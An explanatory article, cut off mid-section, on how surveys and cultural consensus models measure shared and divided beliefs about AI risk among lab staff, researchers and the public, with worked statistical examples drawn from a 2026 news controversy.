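# Measuring consensus and disagreement about AI risk among developers and the public

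## What does it mean to say that a belief about AI risk is shared?

Researchers who study consensus on AI risk try to find out what groups of people believe about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do, and how far the members of each group agree. The word "developers" covers both AI researchers, who publish or work in AI research, mostly outside the leading companies, and lab staff, who work for the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public is the adult population of a country, and users are the members of the public who use AI products.

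Our knowledge of what AI developers and the public believe comes from surveys, open letters, interviews and statistical models of agreement. Journalists and politicians then condense this evidence into phrases such as "AI researchers agree" or "people inside the labs believe". Such phrases can be true in one sense and false in another, as the press coverage of lab staff in September 2026 illustrates.

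### Two accounts of the same people

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

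Many colleagues seemed to agree with Coxon. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Irish Times, quoted a message from a group chat of Anthropic employees: "It's what we've all been saying." Another employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". The newspaper had spoken to a dozen employees across several companies. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* likewise described a wave of support from staff at various AI companies.

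The BBC asked several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, and some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to the Albanian retelling in Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said that staff had not woken up the week before thinking that AI would kill everyone. But Coxon also appeared on the BBC, on Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme, and The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) took its headline from that appearance.

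The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. One shows that some lab staff hold a belief and the other that some do not, and both are true of any workplace where opinions differ. Supporters and scoffers even agreed that the idea had long been familiar inside the companies. The accounts contradict each other only if a reader takes either small group to represent lab staff in general.

### Population, sample and sampling frame

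Statisticians use three terms to describe what goes wrong in that step. The population is everyone a claim is about. The sample is the people who answered. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher draws the sample.

In September, it was unclear even whose beliefs were being described. Coxon wrote of "the people building AI". Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "AI developers" believe their technology could cause human extinction. The BBC's sceptics included people who had already left the companies. The definition of the group matters because insiders reported differences among staff. Coxon said that OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well. Marks said that concern rises with seniority, as Nolan reported. If they are right, a figure for "lab staff" will depend on how many people from each company, and how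 many senior people, are in the sample.

The obvious sampling frame for a survey of one company is its staff directory, but reporters rarely have one. They rely on their contacts and on employees who post in public, and these people differ from other staff in ways that are relevant to the question. Some of the employees in the New York Times report joked that they had lost count of the private chats about AI safety they belonged to, and a colleague with no interest in the subject would not be in those chats. Several of the staff who spoke under their own names work on safety, and people probably choose such jobs partly because they already worry. Safety work and worry are only loosely linked, though. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*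 that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

Small samples can also mislead by chance. Suppose lab staff were split evenly on some question and a reporter picked twelve of them at random from a complete directory. In about one draw out of seven, nine or more of the twelve would be on the same side. A larger sample reduces this error but doesn't correct a poor sampling frame. Ten thousand replies from members of safety chats would give a precise estimate of opinion in those chats, but not among lab staff as a whole.

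### Forecasts, factual beliefs, worries and policy preferences

With a perfect sample, someone would still have to decide what to ask. The statements of September 2026 fell into four kinds, which surveys often mix.

A **probability forecast** gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's "could kill us all" has an event and a deadline but no number, so people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 50% can both endorse it. The choice of event matters as much as the number. Ghaffary cited Elon Musk's estimate, as high as 20%, that AI destroys humanity, and the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave of things going "really, really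 badly". Things can go very badly without everybody dying, so these two figures don't show which man is more pessimistic about extinction.

A **factual belief** concerns how things stand now. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, told the BBC that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Both could be right, even though they seem to disagree, because alignment methods could be unreliable without there being evidence that catastrophe is inevitable.

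A **worry** is a feeling about a risk. Andreas Kirsch, who works at Google DeepMind, expressed one when he wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". How much someone worries depends partly on their forecast and partly on how much risk they tolerate, so two people who agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe may feel very differently about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people outside the labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm and no longer as a thought experiment about probabilities. It compared the warnings to an imaginary head of safety at Boeing telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may still worry about other harms. Jain went on to talk about concrete dangers that need preventing, including the ways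 users or hackers bypass a model's safeguards.

A **policy preference** is a view about what somebody should do. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Neither such a view nor a high forecast of risk implies the other. According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic understand the danger and keep building because they expect rivals to be less responsible. Someone else might put extinction at 1% and want an immediate halt because they consider 1% far too high. Some people have not made up their minds. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon's resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". A survey question with only "yes" and "no" as answers would record him as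 holding an opinion he had not formed.

### Four meanings of "consensus"

People also use the word "consensus" for at least four different things.

People often call a belief about AI risk shared when a **majority** holds it, meaning that more than half of a group gives the same answer to one question. Majorities are easy to count, but they depend on the threshold in the question, so a writer who wants a majority can usually find a question that produces one. For example, nearly everyone in a group might say that the risk of extinction is above zero, while most of the same people deny that it is above 20%.

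Another meaning is a **narrow spread**, where the answers lie close together. When the answers are numbers, this is a stricter standard than a majority. Fifty-one people out of a hundred may form a majority by agreeing that a risk exceeds 5%, even though their own estimates range from 6% to 90%.

"Shared" can also refer to a **common pattern across many questions**. For example, Coxon, Marks and Hubinger all wrote that week that human extinction was a real possibility. Marks and Hubinger both held that nobody has yet solved alignment, and Coxon and Marks both attributed the continued building of AI to fear of less responsible competitors. If many people's answers were related in this way, one could guess a person's view on competition from their view on alignment. Researchers look for such patterns using cultural consensus theory, a family of models used to infer a group's shared answers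 from the agreement between respondents. A belief that varies from person to person without following any such pattern is idiosyncratic. Researchers cannot distinguish shared from idiosyncratic beliefs with a single question, however many people answer it, or with only three respondents, especially three who have all worked at Anthropic. Their agreement might be common to the industry, to one company or to a circle of friends.

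Finally, a belief can be shared in the sense that **everyone knows the others hold it**. Members of the group then have both the belief and a correct second-order belief, which is a belief about what other people believe. People can also hold the same belief without knowing that others do. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press and express fear in private. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they were afraid of looking too alarmist or extreme. If that is accurate, a belief could have been common in the companies for years while each person who held it felt fairly alone. Ghaffary reported that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views on X. Publicity on that scale can show people that others share their belief without changing anyone's forecast.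 Some lab staff went to their executives afterwards to urge a pause.

People can also overestimate how many others share their belief, and those in a friendly group chat may well do so. The employee who wrote "we've all been saying" it was making a claim about colleagues that could be wrong in this way.

### Two groups with the same median

A hypothetical example shows the difference between a typical answer and a shared one. Suppose two groups of 100 people are asked for the probability of some AI catastrophe. In group A, twenty people give each whole-number answer from 8% to 12%. In group B, 49 people say 1%, two say 10% and 49 say 50%.

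| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 10% | about 25% |
| Distance from lowest to highest answer | 4 points | 49 points |
| Standard deviation | about 1.4 points | about 24 points |
| People within 2 points of the median | 100 | 2 |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. With 100 people, it is halfway between the 50th and 51st answers. In group B, those answers come from the two people who said 10%, so the median is 10%.

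The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. For group B that is (49 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 49 × 50) / 100, or 25.19%. Nobody in the group gave that answer or would recognise it as their own view.

The mean and the median each have a weakness. If the 49 people at 50% move to 90%, the mean rises to almost 45% but the median stays at 10%. Moving only the two people in the middle to 1% instead would lower the median to 1%, and moving them to 50% would raise it to 50%. In group A, two people could change their answers to anything and the median would still be 10%.

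Spread is how far apart the answers lie. The distance from the lowest answer to the highest is the crudest measure of it, since one extreme answer can stretch it. The standard deviation uses every answer and gives, roughly, the typical distance from the mean. Both measures show that group B is far more divided than group A, but neither shows how. The distribution, which is the number of people who gave each answer, does show this. Group A's distribution has a single cluster around 10%. Group B's is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks, in this case at 1% and 50% with almost nobody between them. The average of a bimodal distribution tends to fall between the peaks, where hardly anyone's answer lies.

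### Reading "experts agree"

"The typical expert puts the risk at 10%" is accurate for both groups, and so is "most experts put the risk at 10% or higher", which holds for 60 people in group A and 51 in group B. But a minister who consults any member of group A will hear roughly the same number and can plan around it. In group B, the number depends on whom she asks, and she would do better to find out why the camps differ before she settles on a figure. They may have different evidence, or they may have understood the question differently.

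She also needs to know who the experts are. Semafor's headline for Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, attributes the quote to more than one researcher, but the words were Coxon's. People also dispute whether those who build AI are the right ones to ask about its dangers. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A reader who accepts that argument will give little weight to agreement among lab staff, even if it is as close as in group A.

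Two different distributions of opinion among lab staff could explain the opposite reports of September 2026. Staff may have resembled group B, with each news organisation reaching people near one of the peaks. Or most staff may have held views somewhere in the middle, and only those at the two ends wanted to talk to a reporter.

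## How does cultural consensus analysis identify shared beliefs?

A researcher could find out which of those two distributions is correct by asking a good sample one well-worded question. But to find a common pattern across many questions, the researcher has to work out which answers the group shares without knowing them beforehand.

Anthropologists faced this problem long before anyone surveyed AI companies. An ethnographer who asks the people of a town which diseases are contagious gets conflicting replies, and she doesn't know the locally accepted answers or who knows them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* that, under certain conditions, both can be recovered from the replies alone, as if a teacher who had lost the answer key to an exam could reconstruct it and grade each student using only the students' answers. Cultural consensus theory (CCT)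 grew out of this method.

The method works because people who know the same thing give the same answers, while people who don't know have to guess, so their answers vary. Tennis players, for example, agree with one another more on questions about tennis than non-players do. Someone who knew nothing about the game could therefore pick out the players by looking at who agrees with whom.

### What the model assumes

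The model describes each person by a single number, their competence (D), which is the probability that they know the group's shared answer to a question. Someone with a competence of 0.7 knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest. If every question has five options, a fifth of those guesses will match the shared answer, so this person gives the shared answer 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76% of the time.

In cultural consensus analysis, a competent person is someone who knows what the group believes, even if the belief is false. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a true-or-false quiz on general knowledge and reconstructed the answer key from their responses. The reconstructed key was wrong on one of the 40 questions, which was about the star of the film *Spartacus*, because most of the students had the wrong actor in mind. Students who answered that question correctly were therefore wrong by the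 group's standard.

The derivation needs three assumptions. The first, which Romney and colleagues called "common truth", is that everyone draws on the same answer key. The second is that people answer independently, so their answers resemble each other only because of the key. Two people who copy each other's mistakes violate this assumption. The third, "homogeneity of items", is that all the questions are equally hard, so each person has the same D for every question. Real questionnaires rarely meet this condition, but in simulations Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large violations had little effect on the results. They warned against relying on the result for any single question, since that question might not belong with the others. The simplest version of the model also assumes that people who guess choose each option equally often.

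### From agreement to competence

Suppose two people with competences D₁ and D₂ answer a question with L options. Their answers can match in four ways:

- Both know the shared answer, with probability D₁D₂.
- Person 1 knows it and person 2 guesses it, with probability D₁(1 − D₂)/L.
- Person 2 knows it and person 1 guesses it, with probability D₂(1 − D₁)/L.
- Neither knows it and both happen to guess the same option, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L.

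Most of the terms cancel when we add these up, and the probability of a match is

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

We can observe the left-over quantity, the match rate, by counting how often the two people gave the same answer. If we call it M and solve for the product of the competences, we get

D₁D₂ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1).

This is a match rate corrected for guessing. With yes/no questions, L is 2 and the corrected rate is 2M − 1. Two people who guess every answer will match half the time, so their corrected rate is zero.

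The formula works without an answer key, but it gives only the product of two people's competences. A product of 0.4 could come from 0.8 and 0.5 or from 0.4 and 1. Adding a third person makes it possible to calculate each person's competence, because three people form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns.

Take three employees of an AI company, Ada, Ben and Chloe, who answer 200 yes/no questions about AI risk. Ada and Ben give the same answer to 172 of them, a match rate of 0.86. Ada and Chloe match on 145, or 0.725, and Ben and Chloe on 140, or 0.70. Corrected for guessing, the three rates are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. We can arrange them in a person-by-person matrix:

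| | Ada | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.72 | – | 0.40 |
| Chloe | 0.45 | 0.40 | – |

Multiplying the two entries that involve Ada and dividing by the one that doesn't gives her competence squared, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so D is 0.9 for Ada. Ben's competence is then 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and Chloe's is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and we can calculate all three without knowing any of the correct answers.

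With more people, there are more equations than unknowns. The 41 students in the quiz formed 820 pairs, and no set of 41 competences will reproduce all 820 match rates exactly, because chance affects each rate. Romney and colleagues therefore looked for the competences whose products give the smallest sum of squared gaps from the corrected match rates. Statisticians call this extracting one factor from the matrix. The factor is a list of one number per person, in this case their competence. The procedure ignores the diagonal of the matrix, because everyone agrees perfectly with themselves, whatever their competence.

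The extra equations also let researchers check whether one answer key plausibly explains the agreement. It does if a single list of competences reproduces the matrix well. Researchers usually judge the fit by the eigenvalue ratio, which is the strength of the main pattern of agreement relative to the second. The check doesn't work with only three people, because three positive corrected rates always fit perfectly.

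### How accurate are the estimates?

The quiz had an answer key, so Romney and colleagues could compare their estimates with the students' real scores. Mean competence was 0.54 when inferred from agreement and 0.49 when calculated with the key, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. They found similar correlations in two multiple-choice psychology exams, 0.98 among 60 students and 0.89 among 35.

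Exams are favourable cases because they have correct answers that students have studied. They show that the arithmetic works when there is a shared answer key, but not that employees share one on AI risk.

Simulations allow a stricter test of the arithmetic, because the researcher sets the true competences. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) reports simulations of groups of ten people who answered 50 questions, with competences from 0.5 to 0.9. The average estimate was within 0.02 of the true value in every condition. Individual estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for people whose true competence was 0.5, but they would have varied almost as much if the answer key had been available. If the model's assumptions hold, then, estimating competence without the key is only slightly less precise.

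### Weighting the answers

We can then use the competences to reconstruct the answer key. Suppose Ada answers yes to one question, while Ben and Chloe answer no.

On a yes/no question, a person gives the shared answer with probability D + (1 − D)/2, or (1 + D)/2, and the other answer with probability (1 − D)/2. For Ada these are 95% and 5%, so her answer favours "yes" by 19 to 1. Ben's answer favours "no" by 9 to 1, and Chloe's by 3 to 1. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand and the three answered independently, we can multiply the odds on each side. Ben's and Chloe's answers together favour "no" by 27 to 1, against Ada's 19 to 1 for "yes". The probability that "no" is the shared answer is therefore 27/(27 + 19), or about 59%.

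Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each person's vote then has a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)). Ada's vote weighs 2.94, Ben's 2.20 and Chloe's 1.10, so "No" wins with Ben's and Chloe's combined 3.30 against Ada's 2.94. A vote from somebody with zero competence has no weight, and the weight grows without limit as competence approaches 1.

Errors in the competences can change the result, especially in a group this small. If Ada's competence were 0.95 instead of 0.9, she would outweigh the other two and "yes" would win, also with a probability of about 59%.

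Copying can have the same effect. Suppose Ada and Ben have picked up some of the same idiosyncratic opinions in a group chat they share, so that they match on 186 questions instead of 172, while their agreements with Chloe haven't changed. The calculation now gives Ada a competence of 0.98, Ben 0.87 and Chloe 0.46. If Ada answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the calculation gives a 75% probability that "yes" is the group's answer, although neither Ada nor Ben has learned anything more about what the group believes. One such pair matters less in a larger sample, but a whole clique would still get too much weight.

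### How this differs from taking the majority

A majority vote would also have returned "no" in the original example, by two to one. If Ada and Ben had said yes and Chloe no, it would have returned "yes" by the same margin. The model assigns different probabilities to the winning answers in these two cases. In the second, the odds for "yes" are 19 × 9 to 3, so the probability that it is the shared answer is about 98%.

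The two methods can also choose different answers. Romney and colleagues picked four students from their quiz, two who knew a lot and two who knew little. The strongest had an estimated competence of about 0.9, and that student's vote weighed almost exactly as much as the other three combined. With these weights, the four students' answers recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers. All three errors came from questions on which the students had split two against two. The researchers had chosen these four students deliberately, so a random four might have done worse.

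Batchelder and Romney noted that weighted and unweighted counts mostly give the same result in large groups, and that weighting matters when a group is small and its members differ in competence. So a company that surveyed a thousand of its staff wouldn't gain much from the weights themselves.

Cultural consensus analysis can use the pattern of agreement among respondents to infer whether they share an answer. Romney and colleagues reanalysed data from a town in Guatemala where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. All 24 agreed on nine diseases, including measles and arthritis. Their average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence.

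Twenty-three people also sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, a distinction many writers had considered part of Latin American culture. With 23 people choosing between two options, a majority vote would have produced an answer for every disease. But the average correlation between two people's answers was only 0.13, compared with 0.69 for contagion, and no single answer key could account for the responses. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. The vote on cancer was 12 to 11 against needing a cold remedy. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that most people in the sample held that view, but readers would have inferred a local belief that didn't exist.

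### Why about thirty people can be enough

CCT studies often have far fewer respondents than opinion polls. Batchelder and Romney calculated how many people a researcher needs in order to classify at least 95% of a set of yes/no questions, depending on the average competence and on how confident she wants to be in each answer:

| Confidence required | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.9 |
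|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 10 | 5 |

The rule of thumb that about thirty people suffice comes from the figure of 29. At a competence of 0.5, each person gives the shared answer 75% of the time, so each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is the shared one by 3. A lead of seven votes, such as 18 to 11, gives odds of 3⁷, or 2,187 to 1, which is more than 99.9% confidence. The chance that at least 18 of 29 people give the shared answer is about 96%.

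The consensus model can work with thirty respondents because it estimates something simpler than a poll does. A poll estimates the share of a population that says yes, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, and with thirty people its margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The consensus model assumes that everyone shares one answer key and infers only which of two answers is in that key. Thirty respondents can therefore be enough to reconstruct beliefs that lab staff hold in common, but they are too few to estimate what percentage of lab staff expect a catastrophe.

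The table also assumes that the competences are known. The researcher has to estimate them, and doing this well takes a good number of questions, so the figures are minimums. They apply only where agreement is fairly high. Romney and colleagues went no lower than an average competence of 0.5, and thought that the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between people falls much below 0.3. A small sample has to be selected as carefully as a large one.

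### Correlations instead of match rates

Match rates work for answers that are either the same or different, but they work badly for ratings and numbers. Risk estimates of 10% and 11%, for example, nearly agree but don't match. *Cultural consensus theory* (Weller, 2007) therefore distinguishes the formal model, which only handles categorical answers, from an informal version that gets similar information with fewer assumptions.

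In the informal version, the researcher calculates the correlation between every two people's answers across all the questions and extracts one factor from the correlation matrix. Factor analysis is usually used to find questions with related answers, but here it finds people who answer alike. Each person's loading on the factor shows how closely their answers follow the common pattern, but it is not the probability that they know an answer, as it is in the formal model. The researcher then estimates the answer to each question by averaging people's answers, with more weight for those who follow the pattern closely. This method does not give a probability for each estimated answer, as the formal model does.

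Around thirty people can be enough here as well. If the average correlation between two people's answers is r, the reliability of N people's averaged answers is N × r/(1 + (N − 1) × r). For thirty people and an average correlation of 0.25, the reliability is 0.91. Its square root, 0.95, is the expected correlation between the group's estimated answers and its true shared answers.

The informal version of cultural consensus analysis has a serious drawback for AI risk, because it uses correlations, which don't reflect how high or low people's answers are overall. Suppose Ada puts the chances of three AI disasters at 1%, 2% and 5%, and Ben puts them at 10%, 20% and 50%. Their answers correlate perfectly, even though Ben thinks each disaster is ten times as likely as Ada does. A researcher who reported a strong consensus between them would be right about how they rank the disasters, but a minister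 would probably think Ada and Ben agree about the danger.

### Response styles and "don't know"

Some people lean towards "yes" whenever they are unsure. Two such people will give the same answer more often than their knowledge alone would explain, so the matching method will overestimate their competence. Batchelder and Romney showed that using covariance, which measures whether two people's answers rise and fall together, avoids this problem. If a share π of the answers in the key are "yes", the expected covariance between two people is π(1 − π)D₁D₂, whatever their guessing habits. However, the researcher has to know or estimate π.

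They also split 40 of the quiz students into ten random sets of four and fitted a model that allowed each student a different guessing habit. It fitted the data significantly better overall than the model with unbiased guessing, so the students did have guessing habits. But average competence hardly changed, at 0.56 in the more flexible model and 0.54 with the matching method.

Later models add a "don't know" option and let questions differ in difficulty. Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, asked 150 people whether most people feel loved in each of 53 situations. Their model assumes that a person who doesn't know the shared answer either guesses or admits to not knowing, and that people differ in how readily they guess. It also estimates how hard each question's shared answer is to know. Women and people in relationships were more likely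 to answer "true" when unsure. In a plain count of answers, this response style would have looked like a difference in belief.

A similar model would suit factual questions about AI, such as whether researchers have a reliable alignment method. It could use the answers of undecided respondents, such as Aidan Clark of OpenAI, instead of dropping those answers or forcing the respondents to choose.

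A yes/no answer key would force a choice on the group. When Oravecz and colleagues asked whether people feel loved when they attend a religious ceremony, the answers split 51% to 49%, and the model put "true" in the key. The model based this on who gave each answer and how those people answered the other questions. But a yes/no key has no room for an answer in between, so it is poorly suited to representing a belief that something is fairly likely.

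### Scales, probabilities and intervals

*The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) describes a series of models that remove this restriction. One of them, the latent truth model, still takes yes/no answers but allows the shared answer to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, people may have to call a disease either contagious or not, while the group believes it is moderately contagious.

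Many surveys use ordered categories such as "not worried", "slightly worried" and "very worried". Numbering these 1 to 3 and taking the mean assumes that the steps between them are equally large. The latent truth rater model instead places the shared answer on a continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between categories. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, applied an adapted version to 42 teams of researchers who had analysed the same data on religion and well-being. The teams rated the evidence on four-point scales. The model estimated the collective opinion on each question, how sceptical each team was in general, and how much each question polarised the teams. Overall, the teams thought that their analyses "mostly" supported a link between religion and well-being. On two questions, more than half of the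 teams had ticked "not applicable" or "I do not know", and the model's estimates had wide uncertainty ranges. The same approach would work for worry about AI or support for a policy.

When respondents give probabilities, a continuous model is more suitable. Kloft and colleagues build on one that converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before estimating a shared answer. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is more than seventeen times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. This suits catastrophes, where two people disagree substantially if one puts a small risk at twice the other's estimate. The model also estimates whether each person tends to give high or low answers overall, and whether they push their answers towards the extremes or the middle. Its designers tried it on forecasts, such as the probability that a large tsunami would hit a particular country.

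The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so researchers can include people who are certain that AI will or won't destroy humanity only after moving those people's answers slightly towards 50%. The size of that adjustment can matter, because the log-odds of 0.1% and 0.001% are far apart.

A single number also doesn't show how sure a person is. Two researchers may both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but one may think only figures between 8% and 12% are reasonable, while the other would accept anything from 1% to 50%. In the interval consensus model of Kloft and colleagues, respondents use two sliders to mark the lowest and highest plausible values, which divide the scale into three parts. The model calculates the interval's location by comparing the left part with the right, and its width by comparing the middle part with the outer two. As a result, an interval from 1% to 10% counts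 as much wider than one from 45% to 54%, although both span nine points. The model then estimates a shared interval, with separate measures of how well each person knows its location and its width.

Kloft and colleagues tested the model on simulated groups of 10 to 200 people, and its estimates were closer to the true intervals than simple means and medians in every condition. This was expected, because they had generated the data from the model itself. The result shows that the model improves on simpler methods when people answer in the way it describes, but not whether AI researchers answer that way. They also applied the model to real judgements about what words such as "likely" mean in percentages. They suggest using it for risk assessment, for example when experts judge the best and worst case for an attack on a company's computer systems.

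Interval answers seem to suit long-range AI risk best, since few people can defend one exact figure for the chance of human extinction. However, the researcher has to tell respondents what the two ends of the interval mean. If some people give a best and a worst case while others give a range they are 90% sure contains the right value, they will seem to disagree even when their beliefs are the same. Most surveys collect only single probabilities, and for those the continuous model is the natural choice.

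All of these models estimate how well a person knows the group's beliefs by comparing that person's answers with everyone else's across a set of questions. They therefore need multiple questions on the same topic, such as the chances of several kinds of AI accident by several dates.

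## What goes wrong when the sample contains more than one group?

The results of a consensus model depend on who is in the sample. A researcher who analyses the staff of two AI companies together assumes that both companies share one answer key, which is called the homogeneity assumption. If it is false, the model may return only the larger company's beliefs, or a mixture that nobody holds.

### The eigenvalue test

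The model also assumes that answers are independent, that the questions all come from one domain, and that each person's competence is constant across them. Romney and colleagues suggested a weaker version of the last condition for some situations, which is that people who do better on one part of the questionnaire should also do better on the rest.

To check whether one answer key explains the agreement, researchers extract several factors from the matrix. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement that factor accounts for. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody should have a negative loading on the first factor. A negative loading means that a person tends to give the opposite of the group's answers. *What makes partnerships work?* (Mathews and Drake, 2026) uses a version of this test that allows a few negative loadings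 but also requires a mean competence of at least 0.5.

The test gave sensible results on Romney and colleagues' own data. The ratio was about 5 to 1 for the students' general-knowledge quiz and almost 9 to 1 for the Guatemalan beliefs about contagion. For the beliefs about hot and cold remedies it was barely above 1 to 1, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. Simple arithmetic shows that a sample can have a large first factor with only positive loadings and still contain more than one culture, although the researchers wrote that this result would "ensure that one is dealing with a single culture".

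### Two camps that pass

In a simple example, 100 lab staff, fifty from camp A and fifty from camp B, answer a long list of yes/no questions about AI. The camps' answer keys are the same for three quarters of the questions and opposite for the other quarter. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own camp's beliefs, and we ignore chance variation.

Two people from the same camp have a corrected match rate of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For two people from different camps, the rate is 0.64 on questions where the two camps' answer keys are the same and −0.64 on the rest, so it averages 0.32.

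This matrix contains two patterns. In the first, everybody agrees with everybody to some extent. Its eigenvalue is one person's total agreement with both camps, 50 × 0.64 + 50 × 0.32 = 48. (This counts each person's agreement with themselves as 0.64, the value the model implies.) In the second, the camps oppose each other, and the eigenvalue is a person's total agreement with their own camp minus their total agreement with the other, 50 × 0.64 − 50 × 0.32 = 16. The ratio of the eigenvalues is 3 to 1, and all 100 people have the same positive loading on the first pattern. A different competence would multiply both eigenvalues by the same factor, so the ratio would not change.

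More generally, if two equal camps differ on a share d of the questions, and d is less than half, the ratio is (1 − d)/d. Above one half, the opposition between the camps becomes the main pattern and the fraction turns upside down:

| Questions on which the camps differ | Eigenvalue ratio | Negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | None |
| 17% (one in six) | 5 to 1 | None |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | None |
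| 50% | 1 to 1 | Depends on chance |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | Half the sample |
| 100% | No second factor | Half the sample |

Two camps that disagree about everything produce the strongest single factor. A researcher who relied only on the ratio would mistake this for near-perfect consensus. Checking the loadings prevents this mistake, because they are all positive for one camp and all negative for the other.

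When the camps differ on a quarter of the questions, the split doesn't show in the loadings. The model estimates everyone's competence at 0.69 instead of 0.8, so it treats the conflict between the camps as a slight lack of knowledge in each person. It then puts the majority answer to each disputed question in the answer key. At a competence of 0.69, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds of being correct under the model by about 5.5, so a vote of 16 to 14 would give the majority answer a probability of about 97%. The disputed quarter could include every question about extinction, while the rest covered matters that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether chatbots sometimes make things up.

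### A minority that looks ignorant

Suppose that camp A has 80 members, camp B has 20, and their answer keys are unrelated. The keys match on half of the yes/no questions, as expected by chance, so the corrected match rate between the camps is zero. Camp A produces one factor with an eigenvalue of 80 × 0.64 = 51.2, and camp B produces another with an eigenvalue of 20 × 0.64 = 12.8, a ratio of 4 to 1.

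Camp A's members have loadings of 0.8 on the first factor, and camp B's have loadings of zero. Mean competence is 0.64, comfortably above 0.5. In real data, chance would push about half of camp B's loadings slightly below zero. A strict researcher would stop there, but others could easily dismiss a few loadings of −0.05 as noise.

People in camp B know their own group's beliefs as well as people in camp A know theirs. But the model treats them as if they guessed every answer, and gives their votes no weight. If camp B consisted of a company's safety researchers, the employees who had thought most about AI risk would appear to know the least about what the staff believe.

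A smaller minority with milder differences is even harder to notice. If a tenth of the sample differs from the rest on a quarter of the questions, the ratio is almost 13 to 1.

The test can also fail when everyone shares one answer key but different groups know different parts of it. Suppose engineers know 90% of a company's shared answers on technical questions and 10% of those on policy, while policy staff know the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of employee and question, the corrected match rate is 0.41 within a profession and 0.09 between professions, and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is about 1.6 to 1. Romney and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that a failed test might mean that the questions don't form a single domain, that the respondents don't share knowledge of it, or that something else has gone wrong.

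### Bleeding after childbirth in Matlab

A study from rural Bangladesh shows how much can depend on a small group. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) examined why families delay seeking help when a woman bleeds heavily after giving birth. They put 234 yes/no questions to 149 people: 98 lay women, 37 traditional birth attendants and 14 skilled attendants such as doctors, nurses and midwives. They based the questions on the signs, causes and treatments that local people had named in earlier interviews.

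Sibley and colleagues left out the skilled attendants before fitting the consensus model. The answers from the remaining 135 people passed the consensus test, with all loadings positive, a mean competence of 0.59 and a ratio of 5.5 to 1 (the paper's abstract gives 5.9). They concluded that lay women and traditional attendants generally share one set of beliefs about bleeding.

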